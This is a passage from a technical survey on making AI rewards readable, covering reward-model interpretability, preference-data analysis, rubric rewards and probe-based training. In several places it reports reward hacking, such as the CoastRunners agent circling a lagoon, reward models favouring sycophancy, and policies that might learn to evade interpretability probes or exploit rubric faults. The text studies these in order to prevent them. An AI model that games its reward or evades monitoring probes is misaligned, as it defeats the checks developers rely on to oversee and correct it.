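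### Learned training objectives

A search can also return a neural network instead of code. People usually write the formula that turns rewards into changes to a policy. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) replaces that formula with a second network. This network takes in the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its policy and predictions towards them. An outer loop changes the second network's parameters so that agents trained with it collect more reward. The researchers did not decide in advance what some of the predictions should mean.

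They trained one version on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. The discovered rule beat all existing rules on Atari, and beat several leading ones on benchmarks that were not used in the search. The second result is better evidence that the rule works in general, for the same reason that held-out environments are useful in reward search. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. had earlier trained a rule only on toy environments and found that it still worked on Atari games.

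The search used the reward that each environment already provided as its outer measure. A better learning rule does not correct that reward, so on CoastRunners it might only lead the agent to the lagoon sooner.

### Reading the results

Code that adds up a few named terms is the easiest of these products to read, but the names can mislead. Ma, Liang and colleagues print a reward that Eureka wrote for turning an object with a robot hand:

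$$0.5 \times \text{rotation} + 0.3 \times \text{distance} - 0.2 \times \text{angular velocity penalty}$$

The last term penalizes very fast spinning less than slightly fast spinning, although its name suggests the opposite. In the code, the penalty is $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ if the speed $\omega$ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The hand loses 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6, 0.02 at a speed of 1, and almost nothing at a speed of 2. Readers can discover this by calculating a few values, but not from the name alone.

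A reward is harder to change when its terms interact. Suppose a reward multiplies a score for closeness by a score for grip. A firm grip then earns nothing while the hand is far from the object. A person can still calculate the reward for any case, but changing the formula for closeness also changes how much every grip earns.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by asking for a weighted sum of simple terms. When they adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match those of the best one, the correlation averaged nearly 1. The rewards therefore differed mainly in the weights on similar terms, so a person who compared only the terms would have missed most of the difference between the best reward and the others.

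A learned rule has no named terms. Oh and colleagues have released their code and the trained parameters of one version, so anyone can run the rule, but a person can't tell from the parameters how it will change a policy. Researchers have to run experiments to find out. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares methods of producing such rules on interpretability as well as on performance and the resources they require.

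Participants in the humanoid and racing studies judged how agents behaved, so the results don't show how well people can predict scores from reward code or find mistakes in it. Ma, Liang and colleagues also tested starting Eureka from a human-written reward. On every task they tried, the resulting reward was better than both the human one and Eureka's usual one. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

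## Finding out what a learned reward favours

A person can read a reward written as code, but not one stored in a reward model's billions of parameters. To find out what such a model favors, researchers can describe the comparisons it learned from, build a replacement from parts that people can name, or test the finished model. These methods produce statements such as "answers with bullet points score higher". A developer needs to know how closely these statements match the reward before relying on them.

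### Describing the comparisons

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that together reflect its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other captures how the two answers differ, but a person cannot interpret any single number in the result.

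A sparse autoencoder makes these differences readable. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list as closely as possible from a fixed set of components, called features, using only a few at a time. Its encoder computes how much of each feature to use, and its decoder adds up those amounts to rebuild the list. Because the network can use so few features for each pair, it rebuilds the lists most accurately when every feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other. It might represent a pair as 0.8 of an emoji feature and −0.3 of a refusal feature, meaning that the first answer has more emojis and the second is more of a refusal.

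The full method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between answers. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference. A second model then reads the description and decides which answer it fits better in 300 other pairs. The description survives only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values.
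3. Use each surviving feature to predict which answer people chose, holding the difference in length constant. The result is an estimate of how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

The check in the second step measures how well the labels match the features. The average correlation was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, and about 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. Three outside researchers saw 47 of the leading features and rated all of them as clearly worded, but a clearly worded label can still match its feature only loosely.

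The first two steps, which don't use people's choices, show which preferences a dataset can measure, since comparisons provide information only about features that differ within pairs. If both answers to a dangerous request are always refusals, the choices can't show whether people like refusals. The third step shows which preferences people expressed.

For both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, people were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options. A developer can check how answers differ before paying anyone to compare them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which rebuilt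 the method for another purpose, also found it much harder to distinguish groups of pairs by their features in Community Alignment, probably because one model wrote all the answers.

### What people's choices rewarded

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. In LMArena, where visitors to a website vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on conflicting signals.

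Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data was right on 8.9 percent of RewardBench 2's safety questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model trained on the swapped labels was right on 46.2 percent, and accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly. The researchers did not go on to train a policy.

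Movva and colleagues used a score called AUC to measure how much of people's choices the features explain. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair where it won than in a randomly chosen pair where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Dataset | Black-box reward model | Readable features | Share of the improvement over guessing |
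|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

A list of 32 features is therefore a good summary of what predicts votes in LMArena and a poor one for HH-RLHF.

### Compressing preferences into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose explanations directly. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method infers the principles from the judgments.

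The language model reads one pair at a time and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs. The program drops principles that don't help reproduce people's choices or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. The best few of the rest become the constitution.

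To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and count how often the model's choices match people's on new pairs of responses. This test is uninformative when the model already shares people's preferences, so they also reversed every label in the AlpacaEval dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27 percent of the time without a constitution, and 66 percent of the time with constitutions derived from 65 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the effect of a written principle depends on the model that applies it, just as a rubric's effect depends on its verifier.

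The method also measures how often each principle applies, which affects how much that principle matters. In AlpacaEval, people chose the answer with a numbered list 73 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of pairs had a numbered list in just one answer. In Chatbot Arena, they chose the "overly lengthy" answer only 57 percent of the time, but the principle applied to 97 percent of pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten statements from each method per dataset. Of their own 50 statements, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, as did 28 of those from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI statements also missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena. When they combined both sets, 34 of their own statements and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, so a developer could learn something from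 using both methods.

### Rewards in the form of trees

A description of an opaque reward can be wrong, but developers can avoid this problem by training the policy on the readable version itself. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated aircraft. Their reward is a tree of yes-or-no questions about named measurements, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The answers lead to a leaf, an endpoint with a fixed reward.

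They build the tree from comparisons between recorded flights:

1. Fit a total score to each flight with the Bradley-Terry model, so that flights preferred more often score higher.
2. Spread each flight's score evenly over its time steps. The reward for a leaf is the average over all the time steps that end up there.
3. Add questions one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong.
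4. Remove questions that contribute little.

Suppose flight A scores 40 and flight B scores 10, and both last 20 steps. Each step of A is then worth 2 and each step of B is worth 0.5. If a leaf contains three steps from A and one from B, its reward is the average, $(3 \times 2 + 0.5)/4$, or about 1.6.

Bewley and colleagues measured how much this readability reduced performance on three tasks. They took the gap in true reward between an agent that used the true reward and one that acted at random, and calculated how much of that gap an agent lost by using each learned reward instead.

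| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% |

The negative figure means that agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one.

In return, a person can check the whole reward, because the trees had only about 20 leaves. One tree for the chase task had 17. It had learned the altitude limit of 50, but not that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the smallest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. One leaf rewarded the agent for being far from the aircraft it was meant to chase. Bewley and colleagues traced this mistake to a single time step in an otherwise good flight. A designer could correct that leaf's reward without changing the other leaves.

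The comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well trees learn from people. Trees also need measurements that already have names, such as the altitude and distance supplied by an aircraft simulator. Essays don't come with comparable measurements.

### Reward models with a sparse feature layer

For text, a sparse autoencoder can supply the missing measurements. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, place one inside a reward model called SARM. They first train it on the numbers that a Llama 3 language model produces internally, halfway through its layers, at the end of each sentence of ordinary text. They then discard the later layers, fix the encoder in place and train the rest on human preference data. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

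$$r = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $w_i$ is its learned weight. GPT-4o labels the features by reading passages that activate them. A feature labeled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one labeled as calculations and programming has a positive weight.

The sum accounts for the entire reward, but it can have many terms. The largest SARM has about 65,000 features, and 192 of them can be active in one answer. Explaining a single score in full might require reading 192 labels.

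A developer can change a weight without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. This shows that the weight controls scores, but the researchers did not train a policy on the altered reward.

The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with more parameters, so making the model readable did not visibly lower its score in that comparison. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the largest version's score fell to 68.4. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained on far more data, scored 84.1, about 10 points higher than the largest SARM.

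*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses an existing sparse autoencoder to find the 128 features most characteristic of preferred answers and the 128 most characteristic of rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation. A small neural network computes a score from how far an answer lies along each of the 256 directions. The table gives the accuracy of this method and two alternatives on comparisons about safety, adversarial prompts and truthfulness.

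| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole internal representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Selecting directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. When Liu, Li and colleagues used the rewards to filter training data for a policy, the selected directions did slightly better than the whole representation. But random directions, which have no meaning that a person could name, came within 3 points in accuracy. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the labels describe what the reward depends on. The small network also mixes the 256 measurements, so a developer can't adjust a preference by changing one weight, as they can in SARM.

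*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that such methods learn the features separately from the reward, so the features may have little to do with people's preferences. It also points out that a feature's weight is usually the same for every prompt. With a fixed weight on jokes, a joke would count the same in a reply to a request for a limerick as in a reply to a question about chemotherapy. The paper proposes dividing the reward among several specialized parts, with a router that sets how much each part counts for a given prompt.

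### Testing a finished model with paired answers

The simplest way to examine a reward model already in use is to score two answers that differ in only one respect. *DynaCF* (2026) formalizes this method. A program rewrites the preferred answer in a pair, keeping its content but neutralizing surface features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. The prompt and the other answer stay the same. The test measures how much the gap between the two scores changes and whether the other answer now scores higher.

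Suppose a reward model scores an answer with bullet points 1.5 higher than a competing answer. The same facts written as a paragraph score 0.3 lower than the competing answer. The bullet points therefore added 1.8 to the score, which is why the model preferred the original answer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models for specific biases and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found two newer biases, one related to the styles of particular language models and the other to the order of answers.

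A paired test gives evidence about cause because the tester changes the answer and observes the effect. That evidence is weaker if the edit changes more than the quality being tested. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example that it is very hard to create a matching answer of length 50 for an answer of length 100. The shorter version will probably also lose facts or caveats. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also warns that improving one quality of an answer can unintentionally change others.

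The tester also has to suspect a bias before testing for it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step. It proposes reasons for a reward model's preference in each of 50 pairs. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with people and the reason passes an editing test in both directions. Another language model then merges and filters the remaining reasons.

### Features inside a preference model

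A researcher can also look for biases inside the model. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes this for a 7-billion-parameter preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each. They estimated how removing each feature would change the reward on the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change.

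One feature responded to "I don't know" and lowered the reward. Removing this feature raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to parts of web addresses and also lowered the reward. A group of features raised it for polite exchanges, so adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased the reward. Telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong" also increased it.

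Removing a feature shows that it affects the score, but not that it explains the whole effect. Even after the researchers removed several features for web addresses, the model still penalized the addresses. The same was true of most of the other faults. The researchers also looked only at extreme pairs and short prompts, so they could have missed features that matter for less extreme pairs or longer prompts.

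A commenter found a likely source of the penalty in the training data. In pairs where only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. Another commenter asked whether developers could find the same faults by looking at high-scoring answers and editing them, as they already do. The author replied that features also show what else an edit has added or removed, which would help with the main weakness of paired answers. The post doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

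*SteerRM* (2026) combines these methods, using pairs of answers that differ in format to find the features that respond to format. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues instead look inside the trained policy for what it learned from feedback.

### What the descriptions leave out

A feature can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the participants described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, including when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues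 also estimated the effect of each feature separately, controlling only for length, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another that usually accompanies it.

Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. Editing an answer or removing a feature can show which explanation holds for a reward model, but not why people made their choices.

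Feature labels are another source of error, even when the reward is an exact sum of features. SARM's feature for ethical considerations also responds to a sentence inviting the user to ask more questions. If a developer raised its weight to encourage ethical answers, a policy might earn the extra reward by ending every answer with that invitation. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature associated with words such as "think", "remember" and "must", which suggest careful reasoning. The feature also responds to common function words. The paper calls its interpretation suggestive and does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

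The readable features also miss some of the signal. On HH-RLHF, their AUC is 0.202 below the black-box reward model's. A simple predictor that uses all 1,536 numbers in each answer's embedding reaches 0.647, so reducing them to 32 features accounts for only 0.060 of the gap. The other 0.142 comes from information that this predictor misses. Some of that information is probably about how well an answer fits its prompt, because the embeddings describe only the answers, and including interactions between prompt and answer raises the AUC to 0.674. Movva and colleagues also suspect that embeddings capture little about whether an answer is correct, so they removed mathematics and coding questions. The rest could be good judgment or a bias, and a developer can't tell which from the list of features.

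A sparse autoencoder applied to an existing reward model never reproduces the model's internal activations exactly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that calculates how much each feature contributes to a reward, notes that even the full set of features leaves a small fraction of the variation in reward unexplained. That fraction could still hide a serious fault, such as a large bonus for a rare phrase that a policy would learn to put in every answer.

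## Whether readable rewards improve oversight and correction

A readable reward helps people supervise a system only if they can notice a fault, change the right part of the reward, and end up with a system that performs better. Few studies examine all three steps, and people can succeed at one and fail at the next.

### Noticing a fault

In the 2025 experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid world. When they had only the rewards and the expert's ranked examples, 55 percent did no better than guessing. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Three of the 11 made every choice correctly without further help, so reading the reward was enough for some people.

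The difficulty was predicting how a policy would behave given the numbers. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analyzed several measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's, and found a similar division between measures about features and weights and measures about behavior. Someone can know exactly how many points each target in CoastRunners is worth and still not foresee that an agent would circle in a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

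*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward. As the number of features grew, people understood less and reported more mental work. Showing them the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, helped more than the other indirect explanations and reduced the workload when rewards were complex.

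Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate such groupings automatically by maximizing

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the full set of features, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is the simplified description. The first term measures how many bits $Z$ carries about the reward, and the second how many it carries about the features. A larger $\beta$ favors coarser groups. Suppose eight equally common kinds of terrain are worth 0, 1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 11 and 12 points. Naming the exact kind takes 3 bits. Calling the first four "poor, about 2 points" and the rest "good, about 10 points" takes 1 bit, and the estimates are off by 1.5 points on average.

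The researchers measured understanding by asking people to rank features by importance. Each person's score was the number of pairwise rankings they shared with the true reward, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, they share two of four rankings and score 0.5. In both of the study's tasks, more complex descriptions were associated with more mental work, and the size of a description's error was related to how well people ranked the features. The error was related to how well people understood the agent's behavior in only one task, perhaps because the other used more complicated diagrams.

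Breaking a reward into parts may also not be enough by itself to help people understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an experiment in which 124 people tried to understand an agent playing a strategy game. Some saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of what it was attending to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

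### Changing the right part

In the later Lunar Lander experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners who saw the alignment coefficient set much better weights than those who did not, and reported a 30 percent lower workload. Both groups had descriptions and pseudocode for all eight features, and both could check after every change whether their weights gave the higher total to the clip the expert preferred. The difference between the groups was the coefficient, which summarizes agreement with the expert in a single score.

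A robot can also direct people to the part that needs correcting. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm, and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations don't show whether the distance is unimportant to the person or whether they neglected it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose this procedure:

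1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People usually keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it.
2. Compare the variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or did not matter, and identify the features the person probably neglected.
3. Have the robot name those features, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for new demonstrations.
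4. Fit the reward to both sets, treating each set as evidence mainly about the features the person was attending to.

For the last step, the researchers model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the total of feature $i$ over the movement, $\theta_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_i$ is the attention the person gave it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits equally well, so the demonstration provides no information about that weight.

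Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. With the explanation, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when people first watched it perform the task. But without the weighting in step 4, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation's clearest benefit was that it gave the researchers grounds for assuming what people had attended to.

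The explanation did change what people concentrated on. Most reported emphasizing the feature the robot had named, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature. Workload did not differ significantly, and participants were split on which method they preferred. The robot always named the right feature in this study. Because people followed the explanation so readily, a wrong one would probably have misdirected them.

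### Editing a preference model in words

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether people can correct what a model infers about their preferences, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Their pipeline produced ten named dimensions for each subject. To link each name to the options, the researchers had a language model compare options on that dimension and used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into scores. They then found the direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers that best predicted those scores.

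Each participant then made 20 choices under one of three conditions. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three statements that the model would infer from it, such as that the participant loves emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change the statement's strength on a five-level scale.

The program fitted ten weights, $\theta$, to each person by minimizing

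$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss on the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the person's edits. A larger $\mu$ gives the edits more influence. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly left out one choice and predicted it from the others.

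| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Named dimensions with statements kept or removed, instead of no edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Named dimensions with strengths changed, instead of no edits | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The gains in the first row don't show that reading the dimensions helps, because those participants never saw them. Restricting the model to differences that plausibly matter kept it from using irrelevant ones to explain choices. The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as ten unreadable directions chosen to capture the most variation. Neither comparison included a model that could use all 4,096 numbers.

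The other rows concern what people did with the statements. A gain of 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction in 20. The advantage of edits shrank as the model saw more choices.

The film results are a reason for caution about relying on people's approval. Keeping or removing statements did not improve accuracy for films (the change of −0.7 points was indistinguishable from zero). Yet people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits, by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale centered on no preference, and rated the edited model's prediction as more accurate than the unedited model's. For moral dilemmas, where the same kind of editing did raise accuracy, the preference for the edited summary was only 0.47.

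People may like a description because they helped write it. They may also describe their tastes sincerely but choose differently, as when someone who says they love serious dramas keeps picking comedies. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that film preferences are easier to put into words, which could explain why the edited summaries were so popular. The comparison is imperfect because people judged summaries produced with the settings used during the session, while the accuracy figures use settings tuned afterwards. Each person also rated only one prediction from each model.

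People preferred the edited summaries in all four combinations of subject and editing method, but accuracy rose in only three. A designer who checked only whether the edited summaries looked right would have accepted the edits that didn't improve accuracy.

### Changing a language model's reward

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) carried a correction through to trained language models. They turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three smaller models scored candidate answers on these criteria and also ranked the answers, using the constitution as a guide. For each model, they fitted a weighted sum of the scores to its rankings.

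When the researchers fitted weights to the rankings made by one model, Gemma 3 12B, the weights rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see this and replace the reward with a penalty. They then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate answer to each prompt.

The researchers tested the result by asking the model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings. They also reduced it for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the model that graded sycophancy sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

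Changing other weights also had the expected effects. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less moved the models' answers to the right, with little effect on the answers' harmfulness. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful but also more harmful. The readable reward let the researchers choose a point on that trade-off but did not remove it.

This is good evidence that changing a named weight can change a trained model as intended. It is weaker evidence that people will notice faults, because the researchers who found the reward for sycophancy had built the rubric and were looking for that problem. A newcomer would have to check 89 weights, and Sanneman and Shah's results suggest this would be hard without grouping. The full rubric has eight broad families divided into 50 subsections, which could help.

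### Leaving things out

Simplifying a reward to make it readable may remove things people value. The 32-feature summaries of human preferences lost much of the predictive signal in some datasets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that full optimization can severely reduce an attribute the reward omits. Gaebler and colleagues warn that their rubric gives no direct control over behaviors it leaves out, and that training may raise the reward through those behaviors.

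On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflicted, the rewards fitted to Gemma's and Qwen's rankings agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third model and on other tasks. A readable reward can also be long, and people find longer lists harder to understand.

Leaving a criterion out of a rubric can also help when the training labels are biased. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs, and changed some of the preference labels to favor gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models became more stereotyped as the researchers added more bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric could measure whether a recommendation depended on a person's gender, but it had no criterion for which gender should get which job. The reward therefore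 had little way to learn the stereotype, except through other criteria that happened to correlate with it.

### Gaming a published criterion

Another objection is that people can exploit a rule more easily once they know it. This matters when the people being judged can read the criteria, as when website owners adapt their pages to a search engine's ranking formula. But in ordinary training, a policy can exploit a reward without reading it. The CoastRunners agent found the lagoon by trial and error, and policies exploit opaque reward models the same way, so keeping a reward secret gives little protection.

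The objection is more serious for language models that can read their own criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the policy scored far higher when it could see the rubric. This is an improvement if the rubric is good, but the policy could directly exploit any fault in it. Developers can also use a model's ability to read rubrics for defense. In Yang and colleagues' method, an attacker model reads a rubric and exposes its faults before training starts.

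How these effects balance under heavy training is still unclear. Gaebler and colleagues selected answers from fixed pools, so their policies could not search for new exploits. They leave open whether stronger optimization would cause reward hacking. A direct test would train policies on a readable reward and an opaque one of similar accuracy until the reference judge's ratings stopped improving for both. Meanwhile, a developer can publish the criteria and keep the judge's test cases private.

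### Explanations that only reassure

A description can also make people confident while misrepresenting the reward. *reward-lens* tested a common way of explaining a reward model's score, which splits it into the direct contributions of the model's internal components. On two production reward models, these contributions did not predict which components affected the score when researchers intervened on them. This can happen when a component adds little to the score directly but strongly influences later components.

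Training on the readable reward avoids this problem, since the weighted sum of criteria is the actual reward. But the verifier may still apply a criterion differently from how a person reads it. Before relying on any explanation, a developer can test it by using it to predict how a specific edit will change the score, then making the edit and comparing the result.

### Simpler metrics and narrower systems

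The economist Daron Acemoglu argues for simpler proxies in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 commentary in The Korea Times. He attributes cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy in recent models to training that relentlessly optimizes imperfect metrics, such as user approval, engagement and task completion. He suspects that each new metric adds an ability but distorts the model's performance elsewhere. In his view, simpler metrics would be harder to game. He also proposes building applications for specific fields, with metrics calibrated to each.

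Narrow tasks make a reward easier to check. A designer can inspect all 17 leaves of a reward tree for chasing an aircraft, but could not check a reward against everything a general chatbot might be asked. A narrow system also has fewer ways to do harm outside its task.

Simplicity alone is a weaker defense. Engagement and task completion are simple metrics, and so was the score in CoastRunners. The algorithm that predicted health care costs had a narrow job and a clear target, and it still underestimated the needs of Black patients. In these cases, the metric left out something important, and a simpler one could have left out more.

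Acemoglu says it is impossible to know for sure whether successive metrics distort models the way he describes. Gaebler and colleagues found that general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable as they varied the reward, although some fine-tuned models scored below the originals. Their experiments involved much less training than a frontier model receives, so the results don't settle the question.

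### Training on a model's internal features

Developers usually use interpretability tools to monitor a model, but they can also use them to supply the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims, in Gemma 3 12B. Checking every claim with a strong model and a web search is expensive. They therefore trained probes, small networks that read a larger model's internal activations, to imitate the expensive checker:

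1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the policy chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or a correction properly deals with the error.
4. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

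After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes choosing the best of 32 responses to each suspected error. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims, 13 from resolving errors after they appeared, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful in what followed. The original model with the same monitor and inserted corrections already produced roughly 31 percent fewer hallucinations, so training on the probes accounts for only part of the improvement.

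The policy's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for the expensive checker. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 responses gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma itself grade the responses in words.

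These rewards are only partly readable. A person knows what each probe is meant to detect, but not which features of a response raise its score. Prasad and colleagues found that the probes often attended to names and relations, which hints at what raises a score but isn't enough to predict one.

Training on a probe could also make the probe uninformative, because the policy might learn to satisfy it without correcting the error. If the probe read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations while the text stayed wrong. The researchers therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text. The policy could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, though it might still find wording that the probes scored incorrectly.

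By the end of training, the policy showed little sign of having learned to evade the probes. The checker's verdicts on the policy's corrections had improved along with the reward. The reward probes also picked responses about as well from the trained policy's activations as from the frozen model's, although the researchers tested this in only one training run. But the final evaluation used the same kind of checker that had labeled the probes' training data, so it could make the same mistakes as the probes. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might still teach the policy to evade the probes.

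The probes that detected false claims were not part of the reward. On the trained policy's answers, 85 to 88 percent of the claims these probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56 to 61 percent of all false claims. A developer who trains on one set of probes can keep another set out of training, but would still need outside fact-checking to find the errors that both sets miss.

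## Finding and repairing a faulty reward after training has begun

A developer who finds a fault in a reward before training only has to correct the reward. Once training has begun, the policy may already have learned from the fault, and correcting the reward doesn't undo that. A full repair has five steps:

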